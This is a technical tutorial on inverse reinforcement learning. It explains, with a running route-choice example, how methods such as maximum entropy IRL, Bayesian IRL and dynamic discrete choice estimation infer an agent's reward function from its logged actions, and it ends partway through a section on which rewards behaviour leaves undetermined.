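# Inferring a Hidden Reward Function from an Agent's Sampled Actions

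## The problem: working out what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. A reward is a number that scores each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible.

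Drivers' route choices are a convenient example. Someone crossing a city trades travel time against distance, hills, safety, scenery and road condition, but rarely tells anyone at what rate. A navigation company has only a log of trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues, 2023) used such logs to fit rewards to a worldwide network of some 200 million road segments, so that the routes people actually drove would score highly. It reports relative gains in route accuracy of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. The fitted rewards reproduced the driver's exact route on about half of car trips worldwide, compared with about 43% for a hand-made formula of travel time plus penalties.

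The general task is to find the reward function that an agent is maximising, given a record of its actions, the situations in which it took them and some model of how the environment responds. The observer is the person or program that makes the inference, and the demonstrator is the agent being observed, whether or not it means to teach anything.

### The environment and its parts

Researchers nearly always describe the environment as a Markov decision process. This is a model of decisions in sequence where what happens next depends only on the present situation and the present action, and not on how the agent got there. It has five parts:

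- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in (for a driver, the road segment the car is on);
- a set of actions $A$ (the turns open to the driver at the end of the segment);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step the agent has to wait for it;
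- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number to each action in each state. Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the next state as well.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

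The action value, by convention written $Q$, is the same total when the agent takes one particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

A star marks the values under the best possible policy, so that $V^{*}(s) = \max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$.

Take a driver at a junction with two ways to work. The back road costs 3 (a reward of −3) and always gets there. The motorway costs 1 and gets there with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 the driver lands in a jam, where sitting it out and leaving by the slip road both cost 5 and both lead to work. Arriving ends the trip and pays nothing further. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the jam has a value of −5, and so

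$$Q^{*}(\text{junction, motorway}) = -1 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-5)) = -1.9$$

while $Q^{*}(\text{junction, back road}) = -3$. The best policy takes the motorway, and a driver who tosses a coin at the junction gets −2.45 on average.

The choice depends on the −1.9, not the −1, which makes the problem harder than inferring someone's tastes from a restaurant order. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the observer has to separate the two.

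The observer usually knows the states and actions, and either knows the transition probabilities or estimates them from the record. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the typical data set as a list of triples, each containing a state, the action the expert took there, and the state that followed. The data set includes neither the rewards nor the policy itself. Thirty motorway trips out of forty suggest that the agent takes the motorway with a probability near 75%, but the true probability could be different.

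The discount factor belongs to the demonstrator and no log records it, but researchers often just assume a value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention that some econometricians estimate it along with the reward. They also point out an easily missed assumption, that the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions match the real ones. Suppose the driver wrongly thinks that the motorway jams half the time. Under that belief, the motorway is worth −3.25 and the back road is the sensible choice. An observer who uses the true figure of 20% will conclude that the driver dislikes motorways.

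### Three choice rules

To predict actions from rewards, or infer rewards from actions, the observer needs a choice rule, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common choice rules in the field.

Under optimal choice, the demonstrator only ever takes an action of the highest value:

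$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s,a')$$

Under softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of value times a parameter $\beta$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a'))}$$

Beta measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At zero the choice is random, and at very large values it is nearly optimal. The driver at the junction takes the motorway 75% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 96% if $\beta = 3$.

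Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its own choices random, with entropy, the average of $\log(1/\text{probability})$ over the actions open in a state, as the measure of randomness. Writing $H_{\pi}(s)$ for the entropy of policy $\pi$ in state $s$:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\left(r(s_t,a_t) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H_{\pi'}(s_t)\right)\right]$$

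The solution is again a softmax, but over a "soft" action value. In place of the value of the best next action it uses a smoothed maximum over all of them:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s'), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a))$$

The two softmax formulas look alike but give different probabilities. In the jam the driver has two equally bad ways out, so with $\beta = 1$ the jam's soft value is $-5 + \ln 2 \approx -4.31$ instead of −5. This raises the motorway's value from −1.9 to −1.78 and its probability from 75% to 77%. The change is small because the jam is unlikely and has only two ways out.

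The two rules also assume different things about the demonstrator. According to Rawat and Rust, softmax on the ordinary $Q$ treats the worse choice as an error, whereas maximum causal entropy treats the randomness as part of what the demonstrator wants. They remark that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their policy. Economists derive the same formulas without a taste for randomness by assuming that the driver has reasons the observer cannot see. Even so, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of the problem.

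Any observer needs some such rule to infer reward from actions, because the same record implies different rewards under different rules. Suppose the driver takes the motorway in 75% of logged trips. If the driver chooses optimally, the two routes must be exactly equal in value, because an optimal driver would never take the worse one. Under softmax choice with $\beta = 1$, the motorway is better by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and with $\beta = 2$ it is better by 0.55. If the driver is trying to take the worse route, the back road is better.

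Assuming optimal choice also creates a practical problem. People in the same recorded state do different things, and a model with a single best action assigns zero probability to some of what they did. Rawat and Rust recount that econometricians added randomness to their models for this reason. None of the rules describes people exactly. According to Skalse and Abate, a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so observers use simple models that are wrong in some respect.

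### Inferring a reward and copying behaviour

An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour does not need to infer the reward. In its simplest form, imitation learning treats the record as a set of labelled examples, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels, and fits a policy to them. It does not assume that the demonstrator is maximising anything, which is an advantage because inferring a reward depends heavily on the assumed choice rule.

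A policy can stop being useful when circumstances change. For example, a policy for driving to the airport is no use to someone going to the station. A policy table that covers every destination needs an entry for each combination of segment, turn and destination, while a reward table needs one only for each segment and turn, because the destination is only the place where the trip ends. With 1,000 segments and three turns at each, the policy table has 3 million entries and the reward table has 3,000. With 200 million segments, the policy table is infeasible. Barnes and colleagues also preferred rewards because they could compute the reward of every road link once, store it, and use a fast graph search for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every route.

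Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). This is surely true of the reward the demonstrator is pursuing, but less obviously true of the one an observer recovers, which may fit the recorded actions perfectly and still mix the driver's preferences with facts about the roads.

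### How true the reward has to be

How much that matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for.

Sometimes the aim is to explain the demonstrator's behaviour, so the reward function itself is what researchers want to learn. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animal behaviour, and Kang gives the example of a health economist who observes doctors' treatment decisions and wants to know how they weigh risk against benefit. A reward function that predicts the prescriptions but gets the doctors' reasons wrong has failed. Skalse and Abate therefore hold that, for this purpose, the inferred preferences must capture the real ones as faithfully as possible.

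The inferred reward can be less accurate when the goal is to train another agent. People usually infer a reward for this purpose because nobody can write it down. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), cite driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade one goal against another. Any reward is good enough for training if an agent that maximises it drives well. In the Google Maps result, the fitted rewards reproduce half of all routes, which is a good reason to use them to recommend routes but a much weaker reason to believe that drivers weigh hills against minutes at the fitted rate.

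The remaining purpose is to predict what the demonstrator will do in new conditions. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data are almost no help in predicting the effect of a cut. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under different taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

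This kind of prediction needs the true reward, or at least one that is right about whatever the change affects. A driver who minds delay and one who simply likes motorways may look the same in a log of ordinary weeks, but if a lane closes, only the impatient driver moves to the back road. Training an agent to work somewhere new also requires the right reward. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose reward comes from city data may do well in the city and fail in the countryside if the inference has not separated preferences from local traffic. They think this difficulty does not always prevent accurate prediction, and they point to field experiments in which a model estimated on the control group alone accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

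### Where the problem came from

Economists worked on this problem before machine learning researchers named it. The theory of revealed preference treats choices as evidence of what people want. In 1973 Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a statistical model of single choices among a few options, with a random term for whatever the researcher cannot see. In 1987 John Rust, the co-author of the 2026 survey, extended McFadden's models to decisions over time, where today's action alters tomorrow's options. This work belongs to structural econometrics, the branch of economics that tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour rather than only summarise it.

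Control engineers came to the problem separately. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal, meaning that its controller minimises some cost function. The work that followed is known as inverse optimal control. Barnes and colleagues credit Kalman with proposing the problem first.

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a three-page machine learning abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), partly because the rewards of humans and animals cannot be observed directly. Two years later, Ng and Russell presented three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which they considered the more realistic case. They also characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found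 the set uncomfortably large.

Most of this work assumes that the demonstrator has already settled on a way of acting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies a demonstrator that is still learning which actions bring reward.

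## How sampled actions become evidence about reward

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

A driver with settled habits leaves stable averages in the log, such as minutes per trip or kilometres of motorway. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on averages of this kind. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of a state that the observer picks in advance:

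$$r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

The observer knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $w$. Because the reward is linear in the features, so is the value of a policy. It equals the same weights applied to the discounted feature totals the policy can expect, or its feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

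Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. If a driver averages 20 minutes and two steep hills a trip, any other policy with those averages is equally good for that driver, whether the driver likes hills or hates them. If two policies' feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, their values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

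The algorithm looks for a matching policy in a loop:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to begin with and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

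The result is a collection of policies. A designer can inspect them and choose one, or mix them by drawing a policy at random at the start of each trip.

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 75% of trips and the back road on 25%. Each route has two features, whether it is fast and whether it is quiet. The motorway scores (1, 0), the back road scores (0, 1) and the driver averages (0.75, 0.25). The loop starts with a policy that always takes the back road. The weights that most favour the driver over this policy are about (0.71, −0.71), a reward for speed and an equal penalty for quiet, and the best policy under them always takes the motorway. No weights make the driver better than both policies, so the loop stops. Using the motorway policy 75% of the time and the back-road policy 25% of the time matches the driver's averages exactly.

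The algorithm's weights are wrong, however, because they penalise quiet, whereas a driver who maximises a reward of this form and still uses both routes must value speed and quiet equally. The mixture still earns the same reward as the driver. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post, describes their "reward function" as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far, which seems to me the right way to think of it.

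Their driving experiment shows the same thing less starkly. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). After 30 rounds, the algorithm had found a policy that resembled the demonstration for every style. The weights mostly made sense, with collisions at −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, and the weights on those two lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

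Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's value with probability $1-\delta$, it suffices to observe

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. With 15 features, as in the driving simulation, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, that is about 19,000. They used one trajectory per driving style, so the bound is far too pessimistic to serve as a practical guide.

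### The least committal match

Different policies can usually produce the same averages. A driver who averages 20 minutes may take a 20-minute route every day, or alternate between routes of 10 and 30 minutes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a principle from statistics to choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that matches the averages. For three routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and an average of 20, that distribution gives each route a probability of one third. Any other distribution would imply a preference that the averages do not support.

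In the general case, let $\zeta$ be a path, $f_\zeta$ the feature totals along it and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem, in an environment without random transitions, is

$$\max_{P}\; -\sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)f_{\zeta} = \tilde f,\quad \sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)=1$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta_j$ to each feature's constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the last one, then set the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

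$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_{\zeta} + \eta = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta})}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

This is softmax choice over whole paths, with the multipliers in place of reward weights. In the notation used so far, $\theta = \beta w$. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ multiplies a path's probability by $e \approx 2.72$.

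In the previous section, softmax was an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. Here it follows from a rule for the observer, who assumes nothing beyond the averages. The rule would give the same formula even if drivers chose in a very different way, so the derivation supports the forecasts better than it supports reading $\theta$ as what the driver wants.

It remains to find $\theta$. The average log-likelihood of $m$ demonstrated paths is

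$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(\tilde\zeta_i\mid\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

and since the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features,

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_{\zeta}$$

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. If the logged drivers covered more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up. At the maximum the two sets of counts agree, which was the original constraint, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to this method too. Every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so simple gradient ascent can find it.

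Random transitions need more care. For these the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies each path's exponential weight by the probability of its random outcomes. Rawat and Rust note that this makes the modelled agent too fond of risk. Suppose the motorway costs 1 and, with probability 0.2, leads to a jam that costs another 50. Its expected cost is 11. Under the approximation, with $\beta=1$ and no discounting, its value is

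$$-1 + \log(0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-50}) \approx -1.22$$

because the exponential all but erases the bad outcome. Against a back road that costs 3, the model predicts that the driver takes the motorway 86% of the time. An observer who then saw the driver avoid it would infer a strong dislike of motorways as such.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by measuring the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. For example, a driver choosing a route cannot react to a jam that has not happened yet. The solution is the soft action value from the previous section, which averages the values of the possible next states before taking any exponential, so the motorway is worth −11 again. They also proved that, among all forecasts that use only the feature averages and the known transitions, this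 one has the smallest worst-case log loss (the average negative log of the probability the forecast gave to what happened).

In a test on noisy demonstrations of simulated helicopter hovering, the maximum causal entropy method learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The earlier maximum-margin method did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

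### The loop and where the cost lies

The fitting procedure repeats five steps, with $\beta$ absorbed into $\theta$:

1. Choose starting weights $\theta$, for instance all zero.
2. Work backwards from the end of the trip to compute the soft value of every state and action under the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$.
3. Convert the values into action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s))$.
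4. Work forwards from the recorded starting points, spreading probability through the policy and the transitions, to get the expected number of visits to each state. Multiply the visits by the features to get the predicted counts.
5. Add to $\theta$ a small multiple of the observed counts minus the predicted counts, and return to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

Step 2 is the forward problem of working out how an agent would behave given a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner solves it once, but here the observer has to solve it again after each change to the weights. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their 2008 model to the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns. Each turn leads to only one segment, so one backward sweep takes about 900,000 operations, compared with about $2.7\times10^{11}$ if any turn could lead to any segment. But long routes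 need many sweeps, and every destination needs its own set of sweeps. To save more time, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the model to a smaller class of reasonably good paths. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that an exact algorithm for the 2008 model learned rewards better than the approximate ones.

The demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Twenty-two features described each path by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, the methods compared as follows:

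| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The gains in matching are modest, but the difference in log probability means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the real route nearly three times the probability that ordinary softmax did.

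Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, and the other two share a first road and then fork. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over ordinary action values splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, the routes join in a different pattern, so softmax awkwardly gives the same routes different percentages. Equal thirds can be awkward too, because most people would count the forked routes as one if they differed only in which side of a small park they pass.

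The method is still in use. Millard and Baheri (2026), in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, run it separately on each robot in a fleet, partly because it is light enough to run on small onboard computers, and then combine the inferred rewards.

### Three actions and a hundred choices

With a single state and three actions, there is no forward problem to solve, and the inference takes one line. Let the rewards be 2, 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the agent picks the actions with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

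Now suppose the observer sees 100 choices, split 67, 24 and 9. Under softmax choice the log of the ratio of two probabilities equals $\beta$ times the difference in reward:

$$\log\frac{67}{24} \approx 1.03, \qquad \log\frac{24}{9}\approx 0.98$$

The true differences are both 1. These counts are the expected counts, rounded, and estimates from a real sample would usually be further from 1. The standard error of the second estimate is about $\sqrt{1/24+1/9}\approx 0.39$, mostly because the agent took the worst action only nine times.

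The gradient loop gives the same result. If each action has its own feature and all weights start at zero, the model initially predicts a probability of one third for each action. Observed minus predicted is then 0.34, −0.09 and −0.24. The loop raises the first weight and lowers the others until the predictions match the observed frequencies, ending with weights of about 1.01, −0.02 and −1.00.

Those values have the right differences between them, but all three are shifted by the same amount from the rewards the example began with. The choices can't reveal this shift, because adding the same number to all three rewards changes no probability. If the loop had started from weights of 100, it would have ended near 101, 100 and 99. The choices don't determine the scale of the rewards either. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with $\beta=0.1$ give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 with $\beta=1$, so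 an agent that cares a great deal and chooses carelessly looks just like one that cares less and chooses carefully. The choices reveal only $\beta$ times the differences between rewards. When actions also affect future states, behaviour leaves more than this undetermined, as the next section explains.

### A distribution over rewards

The estimate of 0.98 says nothing about how much data lies behind it. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to infer a probability distribution over reward functions in place of a single one. The observer starts with a prior $P(r)$, which says how plausible each reward function was before any action, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the recorded actions $D$:

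$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\; P(r)\prod_{i}\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^{*}_{r}(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\,Q^{*}_{r}(s_i,a))}$$

Here $Q^{*}_r$ is the ordinary action value under reward $r$, so this is the choice rule from the third row of the taxi table.

The posterior shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the observer compares only the second and third actions of the example and considers three possible reward differences, 0, 1 and 2, equally likely at first. After choices that split 24 to 9, the posterior probabilities are 3%, 92% and 5%. If the choices had split 8 to 3, the single best estimate would still be 0.98, but the posterior probabilities would be 18%, 59% and 23%. The observer can be fairly sure that the agent prefers the second action after the 33 choices, but should probably keep watching after only 11.

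A posterior also gives usable estimates for actions the demonstrator never took. If the counts were 7, 3 and 0, maximum likelihood would put the third action's reward at minus infinity. A prior keeps it finite, and the posterior shows how weakly the data constrain it. The posterior is the same as the prior in directions where behaviour carries no information, such as the overall level of the rewards.

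This makes the prior important, and even non-Bayesian methods have an implicit one. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most places. Similarly, Millard and Baheri subtract a penalty proportional to $\theta$ from the maximum entropy gradient, which amounts to using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

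Except in tiny problems, the observer can't compute the posterior exactly, so it draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts at some reward function and proposes a small random change. It scores the old and new reward functions by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. If the new one scores higher, the program moves to it. If the new one scores lower, the program moves with probability equal to the new score divided by the old, and otherwise stays where it is. Over many steps, the program spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

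Solving the forward problem again takes most of the computation, because every proposed reward needs its own $Q^{*}$. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation by proposing changes to the action values and calculating the reward from them. This calculation is easy, since the reward is the action value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The paper reports that the method scales better than its baseline, the standard sampler PolicyWalk, and that it works in continuous state spaces.

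An observer who only wants to train an agent needs just the posterior mean of the reward. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected value under the posterior. The posterior's spread matters when the observer has to decide whether to trust the estimate or what to observe next.

### Noise in the agent or reasons out of sight

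In their models of dynamic discrete choice, economists give an exact form to the hidden reasons from which they derive the softmax formulas. In each state, the agent receives a private shock $\varepsilon_a$, a bonus or penalty, for each action. It always picks the action with the highest total, shock included, so it makes no mistakes. For example, a driver may take the back road today because of an errand that the log does not record.

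The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is $F(x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$, apart from a shift that gives it a mean of zero and changes no choice. With $\beta=1$, let $v_a$ be the value of action $a$ before the shock. Action $a$ wins if its total is $x$ and all the others fall below $x$. Multiplying those probabilities together and adding up over $x$ gives

$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{v_a-x}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_{b}e^{v_b}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_b e^{v_b}}$$

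which is softmax. The expected total of the winning action is $\log\sum_b e^{v_b}$, the smoothed maximum from the maximum causal entropy rule. So the future enters both models in the same way too. For other values of $\beta$, the spread of the shocks is proportional to $1/\beta$.

Kang proves that the two models give the same action values, the same policy and the same probabilities for every observable trajectory, so no amount of logged state and action data can distinguish them.

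The two interpretations can still lead to different conclusions about what would be good for the agent. In the earlier example, the three actions have rewards 2, 1 and 0. If the 33% of choices that miss the best action are mistakes, the agent earns 1.58 on average, and a device that always chose the first action for it would raise this to 2. If those choices reflect private reasons, the same device would make the agent worse off. The agent picks the third action when that action's shock is unusually high, 2.41 on average, and across all its choices it also earns an average of 2.41, counting the shocks. The device would cut this to 2 because it would ignore the agent's private reasons.

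The observer cannot tell from the data alone which reading is right, and so has to use other knowledge. Taxi drivers seem to have unrecorded reasons for detours, such as a passenger's request, often enough that I would not treat every detour as an error. Rawat and Rust also mention a derivation by Matejka and McKay (2015) in which softmax arises because people limit the effort they put into finding out which option is best, but it covers only single choices.

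The equivalence holds only if the private shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and, given the recorded state, are drawn independently at each step. If a driver avoids the motorway for weeks after an accident, the same unrecorded reason affects many choices, so the shocks are not independent and the formulas no longer hold. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted both conditions largely to make the computation manageable. A separate section covers what happens when people do not follow softmax at all.

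### Avoiding repeated solution of the forward problem

Since the models coincide, methods from either field work in the other. Economists also began with a nested loop. Rust's estimator from the 1980s tries a set of reward weights, solves the forward problem, checks the fit and tries again. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to solve the forward problem only once. They first estimate the policy from the log by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state.

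Call this estimate $\hat\pi$. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the action value splits into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot M(s,a) + C(s,a)$$

$M(s,a)$ contains the discounted feature totals from taking action $a$ and then following $\hat\pi$. These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, computed from a particular first action. $C(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of future private shocks, which the observer can compute because the average shock when action $a$ is chosen is $-\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$. Neither part depends on $\theta$, so the observer computes both once, by solving one system of linear equations per feature and one more for $C$, and then finds $\theta$ with an ordinary softmax regression.

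Errors in $\hat\pi$ cause errors in $\theta$, and they are worst for rare actions. An action chosen nine times in a hundred samples gives a rough estimate of its log probability, but one never chosen in five samples gives no usable estimate. Repeating the two steps with an updated policy reduces the error but takes more computation.

Hotz and Miller's method still needs the transition probabilities. Most estimators from the last two years try to avoid needing them by learning directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust describe one by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), which estimates $M$ and $C$ with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique that adjusts the value of each state towards the value of the state that followed it. A further step corrects $\theta$ for errors in those estimates. Adusumilli and Eckardt acknowledge that the older methods are more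 precise if the observer knows the right form for the transition probabilities, but argue that this advantage disappears as the transitions become more complicated.

The junction from the previous section shows a problem with learning from single transitions. After the motorway, the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. The average is −1, but no single trip yields −1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the squared prediction error therefore averages 3.24 for the motorway and zero for the back road, even when the action values are correct. A program that minimises this error can reduce it by underestimating how bad jams are. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain train a second neural network to predict the average value of the next state, and use it to subtract the part of the error due to chance. Their method,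 GLADIUS, does not require a separate estimate of the policy or linear rewards, but it does need to know the reward of one action in each state.

Other recent work keeps the two steps but uses standard methods for each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a classifier to learn the policy and regressions to turn it into a reward. Rawat and Rust also cite Oğuz and Bray (2026), who remove the inner loop by rewriting the equations for the values and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, even with neural-network rewards.

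All these methods make it practical to fit richer rewards to larger problems, but the softmax rule still limits how much each action reveals about the reward. The methods that learn from raw transitions also need a log that covers the relevant states and actions well, and they still assume that the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions are correct.

For some purposes the observer can even skip the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the log of the policy can stand in for it when the aim is to compare policies in the same environment. With $\beta=1$,

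$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_{\text{soft}}(s') - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$$

and over a whole trajectory the value terms cancel, on average, except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy.

At the junction, the log probabilities are −0.26 for the motorway, −1.48 for the back road and −0.69 for each way out of the jam. Treated as rewards, they put the motorway ahead of the back road by 1.10, the same margin as under the true costs of 1, 3 and 5. But they also put the cost of a jam at 0.69 instead of 5. If jams came to affect half of all motorway trips, the back road would be better under the true costs, but treating the log probabilities as rewards would still rank the motorway first.

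## What behaviour leaves undetermined

The log probabilities at the end of the previous section, used as rewards, fit the driver's choices perfectly, but they give a jam a penalty of 0.69 when the true penalty is 5. More data would not help, because many reward functions fit the demonstrator's policy even when the observer knows all of it without sampling error. How many fit depends on the choice rule.

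### The condition for optimal choice

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell found all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They assumed at first that the reward depends only on the state, so that with $n$ states it is a list $R$ of $n$ numbers. In each state, call whatever the demonstrator does there $a_1$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

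$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

$P_{a_1}$ is a table with a row and a column for every state. Row $i$ gives the probability of moving from state $i$ to each state when the agent takes action $a_1$, and $P_a$ is the same table for action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The left side has one number per state, and $\succeq 0$ means that none of them is negative.

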